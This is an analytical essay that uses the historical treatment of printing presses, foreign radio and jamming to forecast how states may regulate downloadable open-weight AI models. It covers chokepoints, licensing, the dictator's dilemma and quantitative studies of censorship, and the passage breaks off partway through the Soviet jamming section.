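# Forecasting how states will respond to widely accessible AI from their treatment of earlier communication technologies

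## The question, the terms and how the cases are compared

States have repeatedly faced technologies that let ordinary people copy, send or receive information without permission. Printing spread through Europe in the fifteenth century, and foreign radio broadcasts, photocopiers, strong encryption and the internet came in the twentieth. Governments have licensed, banned or filtered such technologies, and have sometimes tolerated them or lifted their restrictions. In the 2020s they face what may be another: artificial intelligence (AI) models that developers publish for anyone to download.

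The question is how states respond when people can copy a capable technology and use it without permission, and whether we can forecast their response to AI of this kind from their past conduct. Guesses made without that record have not done well so far. Since DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a strong model in January 2025, observers have speculated that Beijing would eventually force a more closed system on its AI companies. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that the open releases kept coming. The speculation may still come true, but it is hard to use because it includes no date or trigger. A forecaster who draws on earlier cases can at least state the conditions for a forecast: the kind of state, the threat it faces and its means of control.

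### What an open-weight release is

The model behind a chatbot consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Setting these numbers through training is very expensive. Running the trained model only requires arithmetic, so anyone with the file of weights and a large enough computer can do it.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes that file, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. A closed model stays on machines that the developer controls, and people reach it only through the developer's service. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, which are needed to reproduce a model from scratch. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*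 (2026) likewise puts open-weight models in the middle of a spectrum from closed to fully open-source systems. The weights matter most to a government that wants to control use, because they are enough to run and modify the model.

The two kinds of access give a state very different means of control. Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's computers, where the developer can record it, refuse it or suspend the account. OpenAI told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were abusing its models, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running published weights on their own hardware. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* (2024) accepts that developers cannot see local use, but also points out that these hackers had chosen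 closed models although open ones were available.

A developer can also change a closed model at any time, which is a nuisance for researchers. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which used AI models to imitate survey respondents, included an open-weight model partly because users can keep one version and rerun it indefinitely, while a hosted model can change over time.

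That permanence makes a release irreversible. If the developer deletes the file from its website, new visitors can no longer download it there, but everyone who already downloaded it still has a working copy and can share it. The developer cannot update those copies. Users can also fine-tune the model, i.e. train it a little further on new examples, until it stops refusing requests, and Özcan and colleagues note that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards this way by accident. The developer's copyright licence offers little protection either. Meta's licence for its open-weight models forbade military use, but users in China allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

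### What it takes to run one

A model file that anyone may copy is of little use to someone who cannot run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, shows how much hardware a leading open model needs. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) each. The actual files keep some numbers at higher precision and come to about 1.56 terabytes, according to a user's summary on Hugging Face, the website where developers usually publish open models. All of this must be held in fast memory while the model runs. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only 16 of its 896 specialised parts for each fragment of text. This reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory needed.

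The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, name eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which together hold about 2.3 terabytes, as the easiest arrangement for running Kimi K3. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) adds that the model barely fits into a single machine of this type and needs at least sixteen of the earlier B200 chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more accelerators, but this figure is for serving many customers efficiently and is not the minimum for loading the model.

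Most households can't afford to buy such machines, but a small firm can afford to rent them. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out chips, advertised eight B300s at $53.92 an hour on November 12, 2026, or about $1,300 a day. Enthusiasts are looking for cheaper options. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post by a hobbyist, proposes using second-hand servers with ordinary memory, because the model uses so few of its parts at once. This is only a plan, but the minimum hardware requirement may be lower than the official figures suggest, though how much lower is unclear.

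The best open models have also grown. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's model of January 2025 had 671 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has stayed at 2.8 trillion. The smallest open-weight models tested in *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark, have about 4 billion parameters, which at four bits each take up some 2 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop. Larger models tend to be more capable. *JFinBench* (2026), a test drawn from Japanese financial examinations, found a correlation of 0.82 between parameter count and score across nine open-weight models. Size is an imperfect guide, though, since one DeepSeek model beat several rivals about twice as large. Even a state that controlled large computers perfectly would therefore leave its citizens with weaker models, and those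 are improving too.

### Terms

A decentralizing medium is a technology that lets many people copy, send or receive information without a central body's permission. Whether a technology meets this definition depends on what users can do with it, not on who gains politically.

Few such media are fully decentralized. A chokepoint is a place in a technology's supply or use where a few controllable parties affect many users, such as a press, a network operator or a data centre. For AI, the obvious candidate is compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run large models. Websites are another candidate, because NTIA reasoned that a country that prohibits open weights while others allow them will have to block the foreign sites that carry them.

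The parties at a chokepoint are often intermediaries, which are firms or bodies that stand between maker and user, such as printers, internet providers, model-hosting sites and cloud companies. An intermediary need not have any agreement with the maker. The hosting firm Umans began selling access to Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot AI published the model's weights, using only the public download. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, Umans' own account, says that the firm had no advance briefing and shares no revenue with Moonshot. Such firms let people without suitable hardware use open models, and they also give a government someone to contact.

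Licensing, registration and export controls recur in the cases. Under licensing, a person needs prior permission to publish, sell or export something. The term does not refer here to a developer's copyright licence. Registration requires a person to report an activity to the state, but not to get its permission. An export control limits who can send goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons, or what they can send.

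Escalation is a state's move to a measure that is broader, harsher or closer to the individual user than its earlier one. If a government asked a hosting site to remove one model, then ordered it to remove a whole class of models, and later prosecuted people for keeping copies, each step after the first would be an escalation. A new law that only restates an old one does not count as escalation.

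Success here means how far a measure achieved the state's own stated or evident aim, for how long, and what the state gave up to achieve it. It implies no moral approval, so a censor who keeps a truthful pamphlet from nearly every reader for twenty years has succeeded. The same result can count differently depending on the aim. If a few students get hold of a piece of software, a government that wanted to keep it from everyone has failed, but one that wanted to delay a rival's army by three years may still succeed. When a state's conduct does not match its declared purpose, as when a rule "for the protection of children" removes only opposition newspapers, the conduct is better evidence of its aim.

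A state is a democracy if fair elections can remove its rulers, and an autocracy otherwise. Democracies usually also have courts and a free press.

### The dictator's dilemma

The best-known theory of how autocrats treat information technology comes from the late Cold War. In *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*, a 1986 speech in Paris, US Secretary of State George Shultz argued that the leaders of closed societies feared new technologies would loosen their hold on what people read, watch and hope for, but also feared that without the technologies their economies would fall further behind the West. He called this "an agonizing choice", but doubted that they really had a choice. In *Progress, Freedom, and Responsibility*, a speech at Harvard later that year, he called it an inescapable dilemma and asked how a system that keeps its photocopiers under surveillance could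 exploit the personal computer.

Christopher Kedzie, a doctoral fellow at the RAND research institute, tried to quantify the idea in the 1990s. Kedzie (1995) scored countries from 0 to 16 by their links to four email networks and compared the scores with ratings of democracy. One additional point was associated with a democracy rating about 5 per cent higher, and the scores were more strongly associated with democracy than income or schooling was. He inferred from a further model, in which connectivity also predicted national income, that governments suppressing the new technologies put economic growth at risk. An Elon University entry on early predictions credits this argument to Builder, whom Kedzie quotes. Kedzie's longer RAND study had "emergent dictator's dilemma" in its title, and a web notice, *The Emergent Dictator's Dilemma* (2001), still recommended it several years later.

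A calculation with invented figures illustrates the dilemma. Suppose a ruler cares only about the income he controls and his chance of keeping power. Without the new technology, his income is 100 and his chance of keeping power over the next decade is 90 per cent, so his expected income is 90. Allowing the technology raises his income but lowers his chance of keeping power.

| The ruler's course | Income if he keeps power | Chance of keeping power | Expected income |
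|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the technology out | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Let it in: growth 20%, added risk 10 points | 120 | 80% | 96 |
| Let it in: growth 20%, added risk 20 points | 120 | 70% | 84 |
| Let it in: growth 10%, added risk 10 points | 110 | 80% | 88 |
| Let it in with filters: growth 15%, added risk 3 points | 115 | 87% | about 100 |

With growth of 20 per cent and ten points of added risk, the ruler does better to admit the technology. If the risk were doubled or the growth halved, he would do better to keep it out. In general, if *p* is his chance of survival without the technology, *g* the growth gained and *r* the added risk, he should admit it when (1 + *g*)(*p* − *r*) is greater than *p*, or equivalently when *r* is less than *pg*/(1 + *g*). This ruler, whose chance of survival without the technology is 90 per cent, would accept up to 15 points of risk for growth of 20 per cent.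 A ruler whose chance is 50 per cent would accept only about 8 points for the same growth.

Most of the criticism concerns the last row of the table. Shultz offered two options, but a ruler who can separate a technology's profitable uses from its dangerous ones has a third, which may be better than both. Berghel (2016), in *The Dictator's (False) Dilemma*, treats the idea as a persistent Cold War meme and questions the dichotomy. The political scientist Samuel Huntington described a related "king's dilemma", between tight control that stifles growth and a loosening that may topple the regime. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) replies that rulers can adapt instead of picking one of the two. Later versions of the theory allow for more than two options. *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, a summary from Stanford University,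 describes models in which rulers choose a level of restriction, anywhere from none to total. It warns that such models greatly simplify complex and sometimes decentralized processes. For example, a ruler does not know *g* or *r* and acts on what his officials tell him about them.

Political economists also use "dictator's dilemma" for a different problem, identified by Ronald Wintrobe. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) summarises his argument that repression makes an autocrat less secure because it hides discontent from him. Here the phrase always has Shultz's and Kedzie's meaning, but Wintrobe's point can change the calculation. If keeping the technology out also took five points off the ruler's survival, because he no longer heard complaints in time, keeping it out would be worth 85, and even the modest growth in the fourth row would make him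 favour opening.

### Seven questions for every case

Elected governments also weigh a technology's benefits against its dangers, but losing office is a normal event for them, and the dangers they fear may be crime or a foreign army. Studying the dilemma only in autocracies would assume that elected governments differ without checking whether they do. The same seven questions therefore apply to every state and every technology.

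1. What did the state fear? Rebellion, heresy, crime and military loss call for different measures, and officials do not always name the fear that moves them.
2. What did it stand to gain? Besides growth, this includes revenue, military strength and the state's own use of the medium.
3. Where did the chokepoint lie, who held it, and could users go round it?
4. Which measure came first? The first step shows what the state found cheap or natural before it had learned much about the technology.
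5. What caused escalation? A crisis, a failed earlier measure and a change of rulers are separate explanations, and the order of events helps to tell them apart.
6. How far did the control work, by the state's own aim, and for how long?
7. What did it cost? The bill may fall on the treasury, on trade and science, or on people whom the measure never meant to touch.

Kalathil and Boas (2003) took this approach in *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*, applying one framework to eight countries to test the belief that the internet dooms authoritarian rule. They argued that this belief rested on isolated anecdotes, that people who held it seldom explained how a network would bring down a government, and that statistical studies had found correlations but no convincing evidence of cause. They therefore kept each country's evidence together, so that striking episodes could be read alongside the circumstances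 that produced them, and presumed no particular effect in advance.

A handful of cases is too few to estimate how often states respond in a given way. Famous cases are also not a fair sample, because a ban that provoked a revolt leaves more records than one that people quietly obeyed. The technologies differ in what they do, and how well books or broadcasts can stand in for AI is disputed. A few cases can still show which fear preceded which measure, and what had changed by the time the state tried something else.

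## Printing in England, Catholic Europe and the Ottoman Empire

Johannes Gutenberg began printing books with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. By 1480 more than 110 presses were at work across Western Europe (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, 2010). Printing made books cheaper to copy, but not everyone could print. A printer needed a heavy wooden press, metal type, paper and trained workers, so officials who controlled a town could usually find its print shops. They had much more trouble with books from towns they did not control.

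### England's bargain with the stationers

England's rulers at first wanted printers. William Caxton opened the country's first press at Westminster in 1476, and when Parliament restricted foreign traders in 1484, it exempted those who made or sold books. Controls tightened with the Reformation. In the 1520s, as Lutheran books came in from the Continent, the authorities revived the Constitutions of Oxford of 1407, the English church's rules against heretical manuscripts. Harvey (2005), in *Law and the Regulation of Communications Technologies*, treats these rules as the model for controlling the content of print. Parliament ended the foreigners' exemption in 1534, and in November 1538 Henry VIII introduced licensing by forbidding anyone to print a book in English without official permission, though he had hardly any officials to enforce the rule.

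In 1557 Mary I and her husband Philip gave the book trade the job of policing printing. They granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, bookbinders and booksellers, which restricted printing to the Company's members and holders of a royal patent. The charter also let the Company's officers search any printer's or bookseller's premises, seize or burn illegal books, and punish an unauthorised printer with three months in jail and a fine of 100 shillings, half of which went to the Company.

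The members had a financial reason to use these powers. A stationer who entered a title in the Company's register gained the sole right to print it, but that right was worth money only if no secret press was printing copies. The same press might print both pirated psalters and Catholic tracts, so stationers protecting their monopoly also served as a search force that the crown did not have to pay. They could not have enforced that monopoly without the crown's support.

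Later monarchs tightened the arrangement through the Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury. In 1586 it confined printing to London and the two universities and put the archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London in charge of licensing. In 1637 it limited London to 20 master printers and required each to give a £300 bond. The controls collapsed when Parliament, in conflict with Charles I, abolished the court in 1641. One London bookseller, George Thomason, collected more than 22,000 pamphlets, newspapers and other pieces over the next two decades. Parliament, like the king, objected to the surge in printing, and it restored licensing in 1643.

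The Licensing Act of 1662, passed after the return of the monarchy, put the whole bargain into a statute. A publisher first took the manuscript to a licenser, who was a senior judge for law, a secretary of state for history and politics, or a bishop for theology and most other subjects. The publisher then entered the title in the Stationers' register, and the printer put his own name on the book. The Act was again meant to limit the number of master printers to 20, and it allowed the Company's officers and royal messengers to search for secret presses.

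One flaw was that the stationers cared more about piracy than about sedition, which often sold well. Roger L'Estrange, whom Charles II appointed to oversee the press, complained that the Company could not be trusted to police offences from which its members profited. Robertson's *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England* describes a system with many gaps and loopholes. Licensing helped the crown keep sedition out of print in quiet years by restraining the established trade, but it failed when the crown most needed it. The Act lapsed in 1679, during a struggle over whether the Catholic James could inherit the throne, and new opposition newspapers soon appeared. James's Parliament revived the Act in 1685, after he became king.

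Licensing ended for good in 1695, when the House of Commons refused to renew the Act. Members complained that the Company extorted money from publishers, that messengers searched houses under general warrants, and that imported books went mouldy in the London customs house. In a thesis on the end of licensing, Kazan quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay's verdict that "all their objections will be found to relate to matters of detail", not to whether a free press was good in principle. Kazan adds that more recent scholars have given intellectuals a larger part in ending licensing. The philosopher John Locke did lobby against the Act, but he too attacked the monopoly, which made good editions of the classics scarce and expensive. The bargain with the Company had made licensing enforceable, but it also led people who had no wish to defend sedition to oppose the Act.

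### A tax on cheap newspapers

Ministers could still prosecute a writer after publication, but they could no longer stop him beforehand. Bills to restore licensing failed. In 1712 Parliament turned to price instead, charging a stamp duty of a penny on each copy of a newspaper printed on a whole sheet and a halfpenny on a half-sheet. The duty raised revenue and did not require censors to read the papers.

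Publishers soon avoided most of the duty by printing longer papers. The Act taxed a pamphlet of more than one sheet at two shillings a sheet for the whole edition. The duty on a thousand copies was therefore about 83 shillings for a one-sheet newspaper but only three shillings for a paper of a sheet and a half. Parliament closed this loophole in 1725 and raised the duty repeatedly. By 1815 it was fourpence, more than half the sevenpence price of a typical newspaper.

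The radical journalist William Cobbett avoided the duty in 1816 by leaving out the news and selling only his opinions, for twopence. After soldiers killed protesters in Manchester in 1819, Parliament extended the duty to cheap periodicals of comment and required their publishers to give bonds against libel. These measures mostly worked for about ten years, but in the 1830s Henry Hetherington and other radicals refused to pay. Hetherington sold his *Poor Man's Guardian* for a penny and stated on its front page that it was breaking the law. Magistrates jailed hundreds of street sellers, but others took their places.

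In 1836 the government cut the newspaper stamp duty to a penny and strengthened the penalties for evasion. Most of the unstamped papers, including Hetherington's, then closed or began to pay. The duty had kept newspapers out of most workers' reach for over a century, longer than any English licensing law had lasted. But it had stopped working once many sellers were willing to go to prison, and the government regained control only by accepting much cheaper newspapers. Parliament abolished the compulsory stamp in 1855.

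### The Index of Forbidden Books

The Catholic Church had a harder task than the English crown, because it wanted to stop books in many states and ruled only one of them. Its main tool was the index, a list of authors and books that Catholics were forbidden to print, sell or read. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) traces the first formal index to the University of Paris in 1544. Louvain, Venice, Portugal and Spain followed before Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in 1559. It condemned about 1,000 writings, more than half of which contained nothing against religion and were listed only because their authors had left the faith. Printers and scholars objected, and in 1564 a papal commission produced a more widely accepted version with general rules for judging books.

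Rome held that this index bound all Catholics without further approval, but rulers disagreed. Portugal, Bavaria and the Spanish-ruled Low Countries adopted its regulations by royal edict. France and most of Germany did not accept it, and Spain kept its own list.

To measure the effect, Becker and colleagues matched 2,118 condemned authors with a catalogue of almost 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. For each index, they looked at cities within 500 kilometres of where it was issued and compared the change in the printing of listed authors after the index with the change for unlisted authors over the same decades. This difference-in-differences method removes the effect of anything that influenced all authors equally, such as a war or a paper shortage. It assumes that printing of the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the index, as it had before most of the indexes.

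The main outcome is the chance that a city printed a given listed author at least once in a given decade, which was small even before the indexes because most cities never printed most authors.

| Index | Chance before | Change after | Change inside the issuing state | Change outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3% | −1.5 points | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6% | −1.3 points | −2.5 | −1.0 |
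| Venice, 1549 | 1.9% | −1.4 points | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| Munich, 1582 | 1.3% | −0.3 points (uncertain) | −1.2 | −0.2 (uncertain) |

For Paris this is a fall of about two-thirds. Becker and colleagues sometimes describe it as a fall in the number of editions, but their estimate for editions is much less precise. Their figures also show that the early indexes had clear but smaller effects abroad, so their conclusion that indexes worked only in the state that issued them is too strong.

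The estimates for Spain are close to zero. Near the Spanish cities, the chance of printing a listed author was only 0.2 per cent before the index of 1551. Becker and colleagues attribute this low rate to the Spanish Inquisition, which had prosecuted heretics since 1478. Because the method measures falls in printing, it cannot detect the effect of a control that had already kept the printing of listed authors low.

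The earlier indexes did more to contain the Reformation than the later ones. The Paris and Venice indexes reduced the printing of Protestant and other condemned authors by similar proportions. The later Roman and Parma indexes still reduced the printing of other condemned authors but had no measurable effect on the printing of Protestant reformers, whose printers by then had safe towns to work in. After 1564, Martin Luther's works were printed, on average, about 75 kilometres further north. The Church had failed to suppress the movement and was now mainly limiting dissent among those who remained Catholic.

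The harm from censorship is harder to establish. Becker and colleagues report that cities which raised the share of banned authors in their output grew faster. A rise one standard deviation larger was associated with a population 7.5 per cent larger in 1600. However, a thriving port might have attracted both bold printers and new residents, so the banned books need not have caused the growth. The paper's printed formula also subtracts the later share from the earlier one, which would reverse the finding. This is probably a slip, but it is another reason to treat the figure as provisional.

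### What happened to the printers of Venice

Venice published about three-quarters of Italy's books and for decades ignored papal requests for censorship. In 1547 Henry VIII died and Emperor Charles V defeated the German Protestant princes, which left Venice without counterweights to the pope and the emperor. Fearing isolation while the Ottomans threatened its trade, Venice set up a tribunal against heresy. Publishers' opposition stopped a local index of banned books in 1549, and the government withdrew another in 1554, but it enforced the Roman Index of 1559 under pressure from the pope.

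Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2024), in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, followed 27 family firms through these events. Eighteen had printed at least one book between 1520 and 1547 that later appeared on an index, and the other nine were the comparison group. The two groups' output did not diverge between 1548 and 1558, when Venice had a tribunal but no enforced list. After 1559 the eighteen firms published about 6.6 fewer new editions a year than the roughly 13.5 expected from their earlier lead over the comparison group, a shortfall of 49 per cent.

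Comino and colleagues also compared the firms with German and Swiss publishers and found that about half of the gap came from growth among the less exposed Venetian firms, so the gap does not mean that Venetian printing halved. Banned books explain little of the gap, since they had made up only 3.5 per cent of the exposed firms' earlier output and excluding them barely changes the result. The decline was especially steep in literature in Italian and other vernacular languages. Comino and colleagues suggest that publishers could not predict what the next list would condemn, and that writers and customers avoided firms with a bad reputation.

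The comparison group is small, and the effect was no larger for firms with a higher share of banned books. This could be because a single banned title might damage a firm's reputation, but it could also reflect some other difference between the two groups. The timing is stronger evidence, because the gap opened when enforcement began.

Authorities enforced censorship without much bloodshed. They prosecuted 101 press cases between 1547 and 1585, confiscating stock and usually imposing fines below the legal range of 50 to 100 ducats. The printer Giustiniani lost books worth around 24,000 ducats when Italian authorities burned the Talmud in 1553. From 1569 inspectors could enter shops and warehouses, and they checked imports at the customs house. The historian Paul Grendler, whose work Comino and colleagues use, judged that the system kept Protestant literature from all but a few Italians. By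 the Church's standard this was a success, and it lasted for decades. As Rome's influence over the Venetian press declined during the seventeenth century, banned books circulated again and printers eventually resumed producing them.

### The Ottoman delay

Muslims in the Ottoman Empire did not print books in Arabic script, which Turkish then used, until the 1720s. Ignorance of the technology cannot explain the delay, because minorities in the empire were already printing. Jewish refugees from Spain had a Hebrew press in Istanbul by the mid-1490s, Armenians opened a press there in 1567, and Greeks opened one in 1627.

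Coşgel and colleagues explain it with a model in which a ruler who wants tax revenue depends on people who make his rule seem legitimate, because subjects then pay with less resistance. In the Ottoman Empire these people included the ulema, the Islamic scholars and judges. Their authority rested largely on teaching texts in person, and printed books would let people learn without them.

Let θ measure how fully society uses a new technology, from 1 for no use up to θ* for the most productive use. Output is *S*₀θ, and the ruler collects a share β₀*e*^(γθ) of it. His revenue is therefore β₀*S*₀θ*e*^(γθ). The number γ captures the effect on legitimacy, and is negative if the technology weakens his supporters. More use then raises revenue only until θ reaches −1/γ, after which the loss of tax compliance outweighs the extra output. Take an invented technology that can at most double output (θ*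 = 2), and set revenue without it at 100:

| Effect on legitimacy (γ) | Revenue at limited use (θ = 1.25) | Revenue at full use (θ = 2) | The ruler's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 116 | 148 | Allow it freely |
| −0.8 | 102 | 90 | Allow limited use |
| −1.5 | 86 | 45 | Ban it |

The trade-off resembles the dictator's dilemma, except that the ruler stands to lose taxes rather than power. Coşgel and colleagues place the Ottoman sultans in the last row and Europe's kings in the first two. By 1450 European rulers relied less on the Church, which had lost its monopoly of learning to the universities. A printer expelled by one prince could also move to another's territory. The sultans adopted firearms quickly because guns strengthened the soldiers who supported their rule. Coşgel and colleagues also argue that by the eighteenth century the ulema had lost much of their standing through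 corruption and family privilege, and provincial notables had become more important, so the sultan had less to lose by permitting printing.

The comparison with firearms counts against the older idea that the Ottomans disliked foreign inventions in general. But nobody can measure γ directly, so the model can fit almost any decision after the event. It also explains imports poorly, because a foreign edition could teach a reader without a scholar just as well as a local one. Yet in 1588 the sultan let two Italian merchants bring in books, and imports at the time included Christian texts printed in Arabic.

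Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, argues that the simpler explanation historians long gave, an Ottoman ban on printing, was based on a rumour. In that explanation, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. According to Schwartz, early modern Europeans started the rumour, nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted it, and twentieth-century historians made it look like established fact. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, notes that nobody has found a copy of either decree, and that one scholar traces the story to André Thevet, a French traveller who apparently repeated hearsay. Another sixteenth-century European report, reproduced in Pearse (2009), *Printing banned by Islam?*, mentions no law and attributes the Turks' reluctance to print to a fear that their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed.

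Coşgel and colleagues accept that the decrees are doubtful but still infer a severe restriction. Their main evidence is the permission to print that Sultan Ahmed III gave in 1727 to İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam. In it, the sultan promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and never hidden again, which suggests that it had been hidden before. But the phrase is weak evidence for a 240-year ban and might be only courtly praise. They also point to the absence of locally printed books in Arabic script, but a lack of interest would also explain that.

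Schwartz goes further and objects to the question itself, because asking why the Ottomans did not print assumes that Europe's path was the normal one. Ayalon thinks the comparison is still worth making with care. He examines several explanations:

- **Scribes.** Copyists had an obvious motive to resist. But the often-repeated figure of 80,000 copyists in Istanbul would make about one breadwinner in three a scribe or bookmaker, and historians have found little sign that they had an organised guild. European copyists also resisted, and lost.
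- **Demand.** Few people could read, and readers valued recitation and handwritten books. Illiteracy was widespread in Europe too, so it cannot be the whole reason.
- **Script.** Arabic letters join and change shape, so a printer needs many more pieces of type than for Latin letters. This raised the cost, but European presses had printed Arabic since the early sixteenth century.

Müteferrika's results suggest that low demand, more than a ban, limited Ottoman printing. With permission, equipment and support at court, he published 16 books, about 10,000 copies in all, before his death in the 1740s. Istanbul's presses produced only eight more titles by 1800, bringing the total to about 13,000 copies in seven decades, or fewer than 200 a year. Europe's printers had produced an estimated 15 to 20 million copies in the fifty years after Gutenberg. Removing whatever restriction existed did not lead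 to a boom in printing, and *The Order and Disorder of Communication* describes handwriting as dominant in the Islamic world until the late nineteenth century.

The permission gave Müteferrika and his partner exclusive rights, but a religious ruling excluded books on Islamic law, scriptural commentary, the Prophet's sayings and theology. The permission also appointed three judges to check the texts. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that senior scholars later revived and ran the press, which does not fit the view that the ulema were united against it. But those scholars lived after the decline that Coşgel and colleagues describe, so their conduct is weak evidence about the ulema of 1485. The state lifted the exclusion of Islamic subjects in 1802.

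We can only guess whether the delay of nearly three centuries was a successful attempt by the sultans to keep religious learning in the scholars' hands, because there is no evidence that this was their aim. Ayalon found only a handful of Muslim references to printing before the eighteenth century, and none of them recommends or rejects adopting it.

### Testing Cinar's lessons for AI

In *Understanding technology regulation through history*, Ali Ekber Cinar (2025), a legal scholar at McGill University, draws on the regulation of English printing between the 1470s and 1710 to advise today's regulators. He identifies four patterns. Regulators supported printing until it threatened their interests. Interest groups shaped the rules through their dealings with each other. Once those groups had formed an alliance, only an outside disruption could correct it. Economic power determined who influenced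 the result. Cinar infers that influence requires both money and a direct stake in the technology, and that including many different groups guards against monopoly and censorship. He offers the analysis as a way to notice patterns, not as prescriptions, and accepts that AI's speed and scale have no historical parallel.

The first pattern holds for England and for Venice, where printers worked almost freely until the 1540s. It does not hold for Ottoman printing in Arabic script, where support came at the end. Disruptions mattered in England and Venice but did not always correct anything. The events of 1641 freed English printers, while the events of 1547 brought the Inquisition to printers in Venice.

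Economic power explains less than Cinar claims. Venice's publishers could stop an index of banned books in 1549, but not in 1559, when the republic needed the pope. The Stationers' Company was the richest party with a direct stake in 1695, and Parliament still ended its privileges. The sellers of unstamped newspapers had almost no money, but they helped force the 1836 cut in stamp duty by being willing to go to prison. They did have a direct stake, so the evidence supports that part of Cinar's lesson better.

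The advice to include more groups is plausible, but one country's history can't establish it. Parliament in 1712 heard from many more interests than Mary I had, yet it passed a tax that made newspapers too expensive for poor readers. Those readers had no vote, so Cinar could reply that Parliament still represented too few groups. In McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us* (2025), Cinar compares the old printers with today's technology giants, whose wealth also gives them influence over regulation.

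That comparison fits the makers of closed models better than it fits the firms that host open-weight ones. The stationers hunted secret presses because each one threatened a monopoly the crown had given them. A hosting firm such as Umans has no exclusive right to protect. A government that wanted such firms to police users would have to offer them another privilege or threaten them.

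## Foreign broadcasts and copying machines in the Soviet bloc

The English crown made its bargain with the stationers because they ran the presses. The communist governments of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe needed no such partner because they owned the presses, newspapers and radio stations themselves. But foreign stations could still broadcast across the border, and citizens could copy forbidden texts on typewriters and, later, photocopiers. The governments responded by jamming the broadcasts and controlling the machines used for copying.

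### How jamming worked

A jammer transmits noise on a foreign station's frequency. A radio tuned to the station picks up both signals, and if the noise is strong enough, the listener cannot follow the programme. Soviet jammers in 1980 used garbled voices, buzz-saw sounds and distorted music, according to NZPA's *Russian jamming fails to block radio*, a news agency report from Moscow.

Western stations mostly used short waves, which bounce off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and come down far from the transmitter, so a station in Munich could reach Moscow. A distant jammer could also bounce its signal off the ionosphere, but the reflection changes with the hour and the season, and much of the noise falls on empty land. The alternative was a smaller jammer in each city. According to Popular Electronics' *Russian Jamming* (1959), blocking one transmitter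 of the Voice of America (VOA), the US government's station, in three cities took three of these smaller jammers, and the broadcast stayed clear in the countryside between them. The jammers also had to cover all 16 frequencies that VOA used.

*Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov* (1986), written by two members of the Soviet Union's ruling committee, gives the clearest account of the jamming system's size. It lists 13 long-range centres, which covered about 30 per cent of Soviet territory, and local centres in 81 cities. A local centre could suppress broadcasts up to 30 kilometres away, and beyond that the quality of jamming fell sharply. Circles of that radius around 81 cities cover only about 1 per cent of the Soviet Union, but those cities were where people were concentrated. The whole system reached 100 to 130 million of some 280 million inhabitants,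 "with varying effectiveness".

The state also had a type of radio that needed no jamming. A wired set was a loudspeaker connected by cable to a local relay station, and it had no tuner, so it could play only what the station sent. For years after the Second World War, more Soviet homes had a wired set than an ordinary radio. But running cables to every remote settlement was expensive, and short waves were a practical way for Moscow to reach distant regions. Soviet factories therefore kept making short-wave radios, though they generally left out the shortest wavebands. These radios could still receive foreign stations, so the government was paying for both the radios and the jamming.

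### What jamming cost and achieved

Western broadcasters often claimed that jamming cost more than the programmes. According to Popular Electronics, when Poland stopped jamming in the 1950s, its government announced that it had spent over a hundred dollars for every dollar VOA spent on its Polish programmes. In 1980, the BBC estimated that the Soviet system cost $425,000 a day, or about $155 million a year. Seven years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Jamming Elsewhere* cited British experts whose estimate was $1.2 billion a year. Inflation can't explain the gap between these two estimates, and most of the figures come from the jammers' opponents. AIB (2020), a broadcasters' association, calls the claim a "theory". It is still plausible, because the Soviet Union had to run jammers in dozens of cities to counter a single foreign transmitter.

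Jamming never blocked foreign broadcasts completely. The KGB, the Soviet security service, reported in *On the State of Jamming anti-Soviet Radio Programs of Foreign Radio Stations* (1959) that people in some cities could hear Western stations clearly. According to the Russian news site NeMoskva (2026), jamming blocked only 40 to 60 per cent of broadcasts.

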